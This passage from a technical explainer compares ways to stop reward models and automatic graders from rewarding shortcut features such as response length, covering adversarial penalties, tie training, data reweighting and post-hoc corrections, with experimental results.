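| The label came first and shaped the text | A reviewer picks a star rating and writes a review to match | Conditional |
| People labelled existing texts, and an outside factor affected both the label and the feature | One school has wordier students and more generous markers | Marginal |
| People labelled existing texts, and the way the collection was filtered created the link | A collection keeps only long good essays and short bad ones | Conditional |

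(The last case also requires that length have no real connection with quality apart from the filtering.)

People usually rate texts after reading them, so the first case rarely fits a quality scorer. The second case assumes that the parts of a text unaffected by length are also statistically unrelated to length. This assumption fails in essay grading because skilled students tend to write essays that are both better and longer. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure then discards more information than it has to. The assumption also fails in the worked example, where changing S alone would not change C, but the two have a correlation of 0.42.

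Their experiments used a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions of scores are, though they note that an adversary could in principle serve the same purpose. In one test, they attached a random tag to the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews and made the tag predict the review's rating. The conditional penalty was the right one here because reviewers write to explain their ratings. It had little effect on accuracy, and changing the tag altered only 1.4% of predictions. With the marginal penalty, the lowest share of altered predictions was 2.8%, and strong penalties made accuracy very low.

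Another test used the sentiment of a review as the unwanted feature. One model predicted whether readers found the review helpful, and another whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. In training, positive sentiment went with a positive label only 30% of the time. As that share rose in the test data, the ordinary models became much less accurate, and at 80% the helpfulness model did worse than chance. The matching penalty lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training data but raised it on the shifted data. On the clothing task, the wrong penalty, which penalized marginal dependence, made predictions more sensitive when the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones.

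### The unavoidable loss

Marginal independence lowers accuracy even for a scorer that judges content perfectly. In the example, such a scorer could compute Q exactly, but its best score uncorrelated with length would be Q − 0.6S, which has a correlation of only 0.80 with quality. In general, the highest possible correlation with quality is √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between quality and the feature.

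Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a similar limit for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 70% of long essays and 30% of short ones deserve to pass. A grader whose decisions are independent of length must pass the same share of both groups. If it passes 50%, it misjudges at least 20% of the essays in each group. Passing 60% would lower the minimum error to 10% for long essays but raise it to 30% for short ones. The two error rates always add up to at least 40%, the difference between the shares that deserve to pass.

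Within each group, the share of essays that a grader passes can differ from the share that deserve to pass by at most the grader's error rate on that group. So if the grader passes the same share of both groups, its two error rates must add up to at least the difference between the groups in the share that deserve to pass. If the pass rates are allowed to differ, this minimum falls by the allowed difference.

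Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census data from 1994. A network predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 while an adversary tried to detect gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much.

| Weight on the adversary's loss | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Gap in predicted high earners (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 |
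| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 |

Raising the penalty weight to 5 removed most of the gap and added less than a percentage point to the overall error. Raising it from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points to the error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points. Always predicting a low income would have been wrong about 25% of the time, so the highest weight erased roughly half of the network's advantage over that baseline.

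The theorem doesn't explain that damage. At a gap of 2.8 points, it only requires the men's and women's error rates to add up to at least 16.9%, and the measured sum was 36.0%. Most of the extra error at a weight of 50 probably came from the difficulty of training against such a strong penalty, or from losing other useful information along with gender.

*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) separates the extra error of a fair classifier into a part due to the fairness constraint and a part due to imperfect learning. Improving the learning, for example with more data, shrinks only the second part.

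Conditional independence avoids the limit. A perfect grader satisfies this requirement because it passes every essay that deserves to pass, whatever its length. Zhao and colleagues prove that the minimum combined error then falls to zero. An actual grader may still make errors, but the requirement no longer forces it to.

### When removing an irrelevant feature hurts

Removing a feature can also lower accuracy by changing which weights the model learns. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies this effect in linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data equally well.

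Here is an invented case. The quality of an essay is its evidence plus its organization, each measured from an average of zero. Both take words, so length also equals evidence plus organization. By chance, every training essay has average organization. Evidence, length and quality are therefore equal in the training data, and a scorer could use either evidence or length. Training methods often favor small weights, so it puts a weight of ½ on each:

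score = ½ · evidence + ½ · length = evidence + ½ · organization

Without length, the scorer learns to grade on evidence alone and ignores organization. Length had supplied some information about organization, which didn't vary in training. But if good organization made essays shorter, using length would have lowered the scores of well-organized essays, and removing it would have helped.

Khani and Liang found that removing a shortcut feature can lower accuracy even in balanced data, where each label occurs equally often with each value of the feature. Removing the feature can also make a model more vulnerable to other shortcuts. They found similar effects in nonlinear models that detected toxic comments or classified photographs of celebrities.

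They also describe a remedy, robust self-training. One model, which can use the feature, labels additional data, and a second model learns from those labels without using the feature. This removed the feature without lowering overall accuracy, though accuracy for some groups can fall even when overall accuracy stays the same.

### DIR with weak and strong penalties

For reward models, the best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained DIR with seven values of λ between 0.1 and 10. At λ = 0.1, the reward model behaved much like an ordinary one, and its scores still correlated strongly with length. Accuracy on RewardBench was highest at λ = 1. At λ = 10, scores correlated much less with length, but RewardBench accuracy had clearly dropped.

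RM-Bench, whose Hard pairs put the better response in the plainer style, gives a different picture.

| Pairs | Accuracy at λ = 1 | Accuracy at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9% | 74.9% |
| Normal | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Hard | 47.9% | 64.4% |

The stronger penalty raised the reward model's accuracy by 16.5 points on Hard pairs and lowered it by 14.1 on Easy ones, a trade-off that changing the training data can also produce. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points on Normal pairs, where style gives little help, so most of the drop on Easy pairs came from no longer using the shortcut rather than from judging content less accurately.

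The stronger penalty also has the higher overall score, 70.2% compared with 69.4% for λ = 1. But the three figures for λ = 1 average 70.1%, not the published 69.4%, so the difference may be close to zero. Either way, the stronger penalty compares better with the weaker one on RM-Bench than on RewardBench. RM-Bench includes as many Hard pairs as Easy ones, so favoring a style can't raise overall accuracy. If the better responses in RewardBench are more often longer or more elaborate, ignoring style will lower accuracy there.

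Li and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments, which is reasonable if future responses will resemble those in RewardBench. A developer who expects a language model to exploit the preference for length might choose a higher value.

### Copying in clinical summaries

Adams and colleagues found a similar pattern without using an adversary. Six clinicians checked all 245 sentences in 29 machine-written summaries of hospital stays against the patients' notes. The researchers calculated the share of medical facts and actions in each sentence that had an error, then measured how well BARTScore, CTC and an entailment metric predicted that share.

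The researchers tested each metric without adaptation and after two levels of adaptation to medicine. BARTScore and CTC were trained on hospital summaries written by clinicians, which copy less than the machine-written ones (an average density of 12, compared with 39). After this training, the metrics' scores depended less on copying.

| Version of the metrics | Average correlation with clinicians | BARTScore, quarter of sentences with least copying | Average correlation after adding coverage |
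|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 0.501 | 0.30 | 0.529 |
| Tuned on medical text | 0.478 | 0.42 | 0.535 |
| Pretrained and tuned on medical text | 0.468 | 0.43 | 0.532 |

Over all sentences, the adapted metrics agreed less with the clinicians than the unadapted ones did. Among the sentences that copied least, the adapted BARTScore agreed more. For the last column, the researchers averaged each metric's standardized score with coverage, the share of words copied from the notes. Adding coverage more than made up for the adapted metrics' loss in agreement, which suggests that they no longer benefited from copying but still detected errors in other ways.

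The evidence is weak in some respects, because the differences over all sentences are small and a quarter of the data is only about 61 sentences. The off-the-shelf BARTScore also used a larger model than the adapted versions, which could explain part of its lead. CTC is a better comparison because all its versions used models of the same size. Its correlation fell from 0.507 to 0.439, while the entailment metric's correlation barely changed (0.453 to 0.450).

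How much accuracy is lost by ignoring copying also depends on which errors matter. Coverage had a correlation of 0.39 with the share of facts that weren't in the notes and 0.25 with the share of incorrect details, but only 0.02 with missing details. A hospital mainly worried about missing details would therefore lose almost no accuracy by ignoring copying.

### When the cost disappears or reverses

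Ignoring a feature under conditional independence costs little if the scorer is good at judging content. Here is the worked example again, on familiar data, with less noise in C:

| Variance of the noise in C | Best without restrictions | Content alone | Uncorrelated with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

As C gets more accurate, length adds less, so a scorer that ignores it loses almost no accuracy. A scorer held to marginal independence still loses 0.20 when C is perfect. A stronger underlying model can therefore nearly eliminate the loss from the conditional form, but not from the marginal form while length and quality remain related.

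Ignoring the feature can also improve accuracy if the test data contain many cases where the shortcut misleads. Durmus and colleagues' test data contained many such cases, and their faithfulness metric became more accurate after they trained it to ignore density.

The difference in accuracy can even reverse on familiar data if the training labels overstate the feature's importance. Suppose raters add k·S to the true quality, and the unrestricted scorer learns to predict their ratings. C alone matches true quality better than this scorer once k exceeds about 1.3, which means that raters give length more weight than quality. A less extreme bias narrows the difference without reversing it. The developer wouldn't see the improvement by measuring agreement with those raters, because their ratings contain the bias.

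Ignoring a feature is not always the best way to prepare for new data. Veitch and colleagues point out that a predictor that is insensitive to a feature also ignores any part of the text that the feature affects, even if that part always helps prediction. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful. A predictor that must ignore enthusiasm can't use that extra detail to predict helpfulness.

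### Choosing λ when the validation data contain the shortcut

Choosing λ by agreement with human scores favors a value near zero if the validation data (examples held back from training) contain the shortcut. This method can't distinguish a scorer that has lost useful information from one that has stopped using the shortcut.

In the worked example, a stronger penalty on the correlation between score and length moves the scorer through these stages:

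| Score | Correlation with quality, familiar data | Correlation with quality, new data | Correlation with length, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C + 0.94S | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| C + 0.36S | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| C − 0.6S | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

Even with a marginal penalty, the scorer passes through C before reaching C − 0.6S as λ increases, so a moderate λ can avoid overcorrection. Moving from the first row of the table to the second loses 0.02 on familiar data and gains 0.10 on new data. Developers can look for this kind of favorable tradeoff without future data.

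One way to choose λ is to train scorers with several values, keep those that satisfy the right independence condition on the validation data, and pick the most accurate of them. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the insensitive predictor that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate one on new data. The causes behind the data and the overall distribution of labels must stay the same, so that only the misleading link changes.

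With noisy ratings, though, the developer shouldn't require a conditional correlation of zero. When the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, C alone still has a correlation of 0.27 with length among texts of equal rating. The overall correlation needs similar care, because noise in C lowers its correlation with length to 0.42 in the table, compared with 0.60 for true quality. Using the spoken-English grader's target, the correlation between human ratings and length, gives exactly C if the ratings are as noisy as C, but C + 0.36S if the ratings are perfect.

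Another way is to give the rare cases more weight when measuring accuracy. Suppose the longer response is better in 800 validation pairs and the shorter one in 200. Here are two invented reward models:

| Reward model | Longer response better | Shorter response better | All pairs | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 40% | 80.0% | 65% |
| With adversary | 82% | 64% | 78.4% | 73% |

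The first model has higher ordinary accuracy, but the second scores 8 points higher on the balanced average. That average depends heavily on the smaller group, where an accuracy of 64% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Mislabelled pairs also make up a larger share of the smaller group. If raters make mistakes equally often on both kinds of pair, they will wrongly put more pairs into the smaller group than into the larger one.

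A stricter version is to choose the scorer with the highest accuracy in its worst group. Veitch and colleagues used this measure on a language inference task where words such as "not" tended to signal a contradiction. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly lowered overall accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. The measure can therefore be used to detect a penalty that is too weak or too strong.

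Whichever measure the developer uses, the values of λ should cover a wide range, such as 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, with several training runs at each. If two values reduce the dependence about equally, the smaller is usually the better choice. In Zhao and Gordon's income task, this would mean choosing a weight of 5 over 50, which would avoid 3.5 points of error.

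## Is it better to change the training data?

Changing the training data can be better, especially if the developer can change the shortcut feature in a response without changing its quality. Adversarial training leaves the data alone and penalizes the scorer for learning the link between the feature and the human labels. Developers can instead break that link in the data by removing preference pairs, adding new ones or changing how much each pair counts, so that training no longer rewards the scorer for learning it.

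The scorer then trains in the ordinary way, without an adversary that might fall behind it. The hard part is now preparing the data, because someone has to decide which responses are equally good.

### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

If longer responses win 60% of the first 10,000 pairs, they will probably also win about 60% of the next million. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out how much weight training gives to a feature like length. The paper analyzes DPO, but its argument also applies to a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

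Here is a simple version. Suppose the reward is a · content + b · length. For each pair, subtract the worse response's content and length from the better one's. Let m_c and m_s be the averages of these two differences, and let k be the average of their product, on a scale where the average square of each difference is 1. If the two rewards in a pair are usually close, the weight on length after training on unlimited data is

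b = 2(m_s − k · m_c) / (1 − k²)

With m_c = 0.3, m_s = 0.2 and k = 0.5, b is 0.13. Collecting more pairs won't lower b, because the number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula.

The weight on length, b, can come from length predicting the winner directly (m_s) or from length varying with content (k). If m_s were 0 in this example, b would be −0.4, and the scorer would penalize length.

Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is nonzero except in special cases. In one such case, people choose by content alone, following the Bradley-Terry model, and the scorer measures content perfectly. Then m_s equals k · m_c and b is zero, however closely length and content are related. So in this simple model, length gets weight only if it helps predict the labels beyond what the scorer's measure of content already predicts. That happens when raters reward length or when the scorer judges content poorly.

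The same thing happened with a small neural network that Moya and colleagues trained on artificial preferences. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, its accuracy stayed near 25% even as they added training data.

### Filtering, balancing and curation

The simplest fix is to delete the training pairs that teach the shortcut. In the formatting experiment by Li and colleagues, this ended the preference for bold text and lists but lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Filtering was easy here because the researchers had planted the biased pairs and knew which ones to delete.

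A developer can't filter out length this way and can only balance the data. If the longer response wins 60,000 of 100,000 pairs, deleting 20,000 of those pairs at random leaves longer and shorter responses with 40,000 wins each. Length then no longer predicts the winner, but the developer has lost a fifth of the data.

Balancing also overcorrects if longer responses really are better on average. In the previous section's worked example, C measured content with some noise and S was length. Deleting pairs until winners and losers had the same average length would produce roughly the scorer C − 0.6S (if the rewards in each pair are close). That scorer would be less accurate than C alone, as would the one produced by an ordinary adversary.

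Companies usually collect many more pairs and have people and language models discard the bad ones. *Patterning in Practice* reports that the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, were trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Their robustness to length and formatting is state-of-the-art on RM-Bench. Their training set is about 350 times as large as the one in *Patterning in Practice*.

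It is hard to tell how much of this robustness comes from the selection, though the formula above suggests that size alone wouldn't be enough. Curation on this scale doesn't remove every shortcut. *Patterning in Practice* cites a study that found persistent biases, including a length bias, in a group of reward models that included this series.

### Adding pairs that break the link

A developer can also add counterfactual pairs, in which one response is an edited version of the other. For example, a correct answer might be paired with a longer version that contains an error, and the shorter one labelled as better. Enough such pairs would stop length from predicting which response is labelled as better.

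Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, create extra pairs without writing or editing anything. They borrow responses from other prompts and label the new pairs by these rules:

- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original label stays.
- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

For a question about boiling eggs, a short answer about eggs therefore beats a long, well-formatted answer about tax law.

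This gives 14 new pairs for each original one, and most are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran a random half of them through an ordinary reward model and kept only the pairs where the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The better response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, and the new data were much more balanced. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

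| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

RRM gained 14 points on difficult chat questions but lost 4 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts matter less in mathematics and code. Another possible reason is that off-topic responses mainly teach a scorer to check relevance, which doesn't help it distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one.

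The method also leaves the original pairs in the data, and the longer response wins those as often as before. A reward model could still learn to check relevance when one response is off topic and to use length when neither is. The results suggest this didn't fully happen. Language models trained on RRM's choices wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for the ordinary reward model. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5%, up from 33.5%. Bukharin and colleagues also found RRM's added pairs effective.

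Crome, a 2025 method based on "causal rubrics" (descriptions of the qualities that ought to decide the score), adds synthetic counterfactual responses. Like RRM, it aims to work without a list of shortcuts. *Patterning in Practice* notes that Crome's evaluation omits RM-Bench, so its effect on length and formatting is hard to compare with the other results here.

In *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, Philip and Tashu (2024) also retrained essay graders on altered essays. They picked out an essay's important sentences, masked a phrase in each and had a language model fill the gap. A filter kept only replacements that seemed typical of essays with the same score. On one topic, a grader's agreement with human marks (quadratic weighted kappa) fell from 0.762 on the original essays to 0.707 when the test set included altered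 ones. After retraining on both kinds of essay, agreement was 0.827.

The last figure comes from a test on augmented data, so it doesn't show that the grader got better at marking ordinary essays. The altered essays also kept their original marks, and no human checked whether those marks still fit. The method makes a grader less sensitive to changes in wording in general, which is a different aim from removing a known shortcut such as length.

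### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut feature. Moya and colleagues add ties to ordinary preference data and choose the "better" response in each by a coin flip. Since the flip is unpredictable, a scorer minimizes its average loss on ties, at 0.69, by giving both responses the same reward. If the feature is length, for example, and the scorer gives the longer response a reward 1 higher, the average loss rises to 0.81.

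In the formula for b, ties change only the denominator. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and t the average squared length difference within the ties. Then

b = 2(m_s − k · m_c) / (1 + t(1 − α)/α − k²)

If half the pairs are ties and t is 1, the weight on length in the example falls from 0.13 to 0.06. The weight on content rises slightly, from 0.53 to 0.57, because the two responses in a tie have the same content, so the coin flips don't penalize its use.

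Ties also work better than balancing when a feature partly reflects quality. In the worked example with C and S, using as many ties as ordinary pairs, with length differences of the usual size, changes the scorer from roughly C + 0.94S to C + 0.37S. Adding more ties moves it toward C alone, not C − 0.6S. Longer texts would still score higher on average because they tend to have better content, but padding would barely raise the score.

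But a useful tie needs more than equal quality. If the developer picks two unrelated texts that happen to be equally good, any difference in C between them is noise, so the coin flips penalize the use of C as well as S. In the worked example, ties picked at random in this way shrink both weights by the same factor, and the scorer ranks every text exactly as before. A tie works best if the two texts match on whatever the scorer uses to judge content, for example because one is a padded copy of the other. Otherwise, the two texts should have an unusually large difference in length.

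This may be why the ties in RRM had little effect. Each tie pairs two off-topic responses that differ in almost everything, and leaving the ties out lowered the length-adjusted win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7%.

Moya and colleagues tested ties by training a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as building age and lobby size predicted the better hotel in the training data but had no effect on quality. The ties were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality that differed as much as possible in those details.

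| Test data | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Shortcut suppressed | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Shortcut reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

Training with ties did not hurt performance on familiar data, and it improved performance by 22.5 points where the shortcut was misleading. The model trained with ties did better with the shortcut reversed than with it suppressed, which is odd because a model that ignored the shortcut should do about equally well on both tests, unless one was easier.

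The experiment is artificial, and real preference data would be much harder to work with. Nobody can compute the quality of a chatbot response from three numbers, and Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties on a large scale as an open problem. A commenter on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the method, asked what happens when a developer can judge only whether two responses look equally good after careful inspection. According to the reply, ties can't make a scorer more accurate than that careful judgment, but they can make it rely less on what looks good at a glance.

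Coin-flip labels may also do harm in ordinary tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that tied pairs could lower performance in translation and summarization. Two versions of DPO that treat a tie as a third possible outcome avoided this drop.

### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the scorer already gives both responses the same reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to choose a small number of ties from a larger pool. If d is the current difference in reward, a tie changes the weight on the shortcut by an amount proportional to ½ · tanh(d/2), which is 0.05 when d is 0.2 and 0.38 when d is 2.

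They compare two ways of choosing ties. One estimates how much each tie would reduce the scorer's reliance on the shortcut after the rest of the model has adjusted. This requires gradient calculations that take a lot of compute, but it can also identify ties that would increase the reliance. The other ranks ties by the size of d, which takes less compute because it only requires running the trained model on them.

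The method that needs fewer resources did about as well as the more demanding one on the hotel task and better on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safe response to a prompt was always the better one. The researchers usually gave it more emojis than the unsafe response in training and fewer in the test. When the shortcut was reversed, a model trained with 500 ties chosen by d was right on 92.1% of the hotel tests, while one trained with 500 random ties was right on 74.6%. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

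Both tasks used edits that left quality almost unchanged. With real responses, an edit can damage the response, which can also produce a large difference in reward. Choosing ties by d could then favor pairs that differ most in quality, and training on them would teach the scorer to ignore real differences. Someone would have to check the selected ties, but checking 500 is far easier than checking every candidate.

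### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

*Patterning in Practice* changes how much each pair counts. Its method, patterning, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, then sample many versions of it with slightly different parameters.
2. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. If the versions that fit a certain pair well also do well on Hard, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
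3. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and calculate the smallest change in the weights that should produce it.
4. Train the reward model again with the new weights.

The estimate in step 2 is −Cov(φ, ℓ − L) across the sampled versions, where ℓ is the pair's loss, φ is the split's loss and L is the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the split's loss. Some of the resulting weights are below zero, and for those pairs the method swaps the labels of the two responses, so that the formerly worse one counts as better.

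The researchers applied this to 74,508 Skywork pairs and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. The simple target treats each of the three splits as a whole, while the detailed one treats five kinds of prompt separately. The figures are averages over five training runs, and changes are in percentage points.

| Test | Ordinary accuracy | Change, simple target | Change, detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
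| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | +14.2 | +10.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | −1.4 | −4.3 |

With the simple target, the gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 45 points to 17. But the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gain on Hard is probably larger than a developer would see on an unrelated test. The fall on Easy was part of the target. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but not fully independent, because the researchers also consulted it when they chose their settings.

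The gain on Hard was also uneven, at 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for code. On safety prompts that deserve an answer, accuracy on Easy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Patterning had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently because they also teach the scorer to prefer longer responses. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining removed about two-thirds of the drop without reducing the overall gain on Hard.

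When something goes wrong, a developer who changed the training data can read the pairs responsible, which is much easier than inspecting an adversary's gradient.

Estimating the effects of all the pairs took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. Other models in the same family can reuse the weights. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

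### How do these methods compare with adversarial training?

The table compares what each approach requires and how it treats a feature that partly deserves credit.

| Approach | Must someone measure the feature? | Must someone name it? | New data | Credit the feature deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, in every training example | Yes | None | An ordinary adversary removes it; one that also sees true quality keeps it |
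| Balancing | Yes | Yes | None, but it discards pairs | Removes it |
| Edited pairs and ties | No, if someone can edit it | Usually | Edited responses, with checks on their quality | Keeps it, if the edits leave quality unchanged |
| RRM | No | No | Responses borrowed from other prompts | Probably weakens it |
| Patterning | No | No, but a benchmark must expose it | None | Depends on the benchmark |
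| Large-scale curation | No | No | Possibly millions of pairs | Depends on who selects the pairs |

A program can count the words in a response exactly, but it is hard to make the response longer without also making it clearer or duller. Flattery is hard to measure in ordinary responses, but a writer can easily add a compliment to one. An adversary therefore suits length better than flattery, and edited pairs suit flattery better.

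A few studies have tested both approaches on the same data. In Li and colleagues' formatting experiment with reward models, filtering and DIR's trained penalty removed the planted preference about equally well, but DIR had higher accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench. In the hiring experiments, deleting gendered words narrowed the gap between men and women more than adversarial training did, but the adversarially trained scorer found more of the best candidates.

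Liu and colleagues compared RRM with ODIN, which penalizes the correlation between reward and length. Language models trained with ODIN wrote shorter responses, averaging 1,559 characters compared with 1,723 for RRM. RRM had the higher length-adjusted win rate (52.5% compared with 48.3%), and the two were nearly equal on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations. ODIN corrects only for length, so RRM's higher win rate may come from correcting other shortcuts.

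Patterning and DIR can be compared more loosely, since both used Skywork preference pairs and tested reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B on RM-Bench. In *Patterning in Practice*, the gap between Easy and Hard was 40 points for the ordinary model and 35 for the model trained with weights calculated for Gemma. DIR with a strong penalty had a gap of about 10 points, and it adds minutes to training rather than thousands of GPU-hours. However, patterning would probably have done better with weights calculated for Llama itself, and the two studies used different training settings.

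## Is it better to correct a scorer after training?

Correcting a finished scorer is better if nobody can retrain it, and it is often good enough if the shortcut adds about the same amount to every score. But correction can't add a judgment of quality that the scorer never learned to make.

Many graders are now commercial language models, and only the companies that built them can change their weights. Anyone else can rewrite the prompt or adjust the scores, but can't train the model against an adversary. With an open model, developers can also edit the scorer's internal representation while it runs, without changing its weights.

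### A fixed penalty for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character:

corrected score = score − α · length

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a length penalty from earlier work, α = 0.001 per character, which takes half a point off a response with 500 extra characters. Reward models use different scales, so half a point may reverse most comparisons for one model and almost none for another. Across 33 reward models, the penalty lowered the average absolute Spearman correlation between reward and length on RewardBench only from 0.29 to 0.21. Some reward models already preferred short responses, and the penalty made that bias worse.

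### Estimating the effect of length

Huang and colleagues propose estimating the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that each reward is a sum of two parts:

reward = true reward + b(length)

The program uses local regression to correct rewards for length. For a response of 1,200 characters, it fits a line to the rewards of the scored responses closest to that length, giving the closest ones the most weight. The line's value at 1,200 characters estimates the average reward for that length, which the program subtracts from the response's reward. Because local regression fits a new line at each length, it can follow a curved relationship between length and reward, which a fixed penalty can't.

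Local regression lowered the average correlation with length to 0.02. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The best version, which also included the fixed penalty, raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, and no model lost more than about a point. Using local regression to correct for the number of lists in a response, instead of its length, gained 1.9 points.

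But it can overcorrect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tested both corrections on RM-Bench, where the better response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
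| GRM | Local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

Local regression nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard for GRM, but it reversed the gap for FsfairX, which then favored the plainer response. This may be because the regression pools responses to different prompts. If prompts that need long answers also tend to get higher rewards, the correction will subtract more for length than the reward model adds when it compares two answers to the same prompt.

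Local regression also assumes, as Huang and colleagues state explicitly, that responses of different lengths in the data used for the fit are equally good on average. If they aren't, the correction also removes real differences in quality. In the earlier worked example, C was a noisy measure of content, S was length, and longer texts were better on average. The unrestricted scorer was C + 0.94S. Its average score rises by 1.54 for each unit of length, of which 0.94 is the shortcut and 0.6 comes from better content. Subtracting the average score at each length therefore gives C − 0.6S, the same overcorrected scorer that ordinary adversarial training aims for.

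### Win rates at equal length

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the correction behind the length-adjusted win rates in earlier sections. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

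To answer this, they fit a regression to the judge's decisions:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d) + ψ · γ)

θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. The length difference d is the model's length minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function is bounded between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The last term accounts for differences between instructions, where γ is an instruction's difficulty for the baseline and ψ measures how strongly the model's chances depend on that difficulty.

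The length-controlled win rate leaves out the middle term:

100 · average over instructions of σ(θ + ψ · γ)

Suppose θ + ψ · γ is −0.4 for some instruction, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Because tanh(1) is 0.76, the regression predicts that the model wins with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. At equal length, the prediction is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the judge's preference for length raises the model's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points.

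Dubois and colleagues checked the correction by asking models to answer concisely, normally or in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Win rate (concise / normal / detailed) | Length-controlled win rate (concise / normal / detailed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% / 50.0% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% / 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 15.7% / 24.4% | 18.2% / 25.3% / 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo but only part of it for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining difference may be justified, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

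The Spearman correlation with human rankings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous pairs of responses, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The increase is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may themselves favor longer answers.

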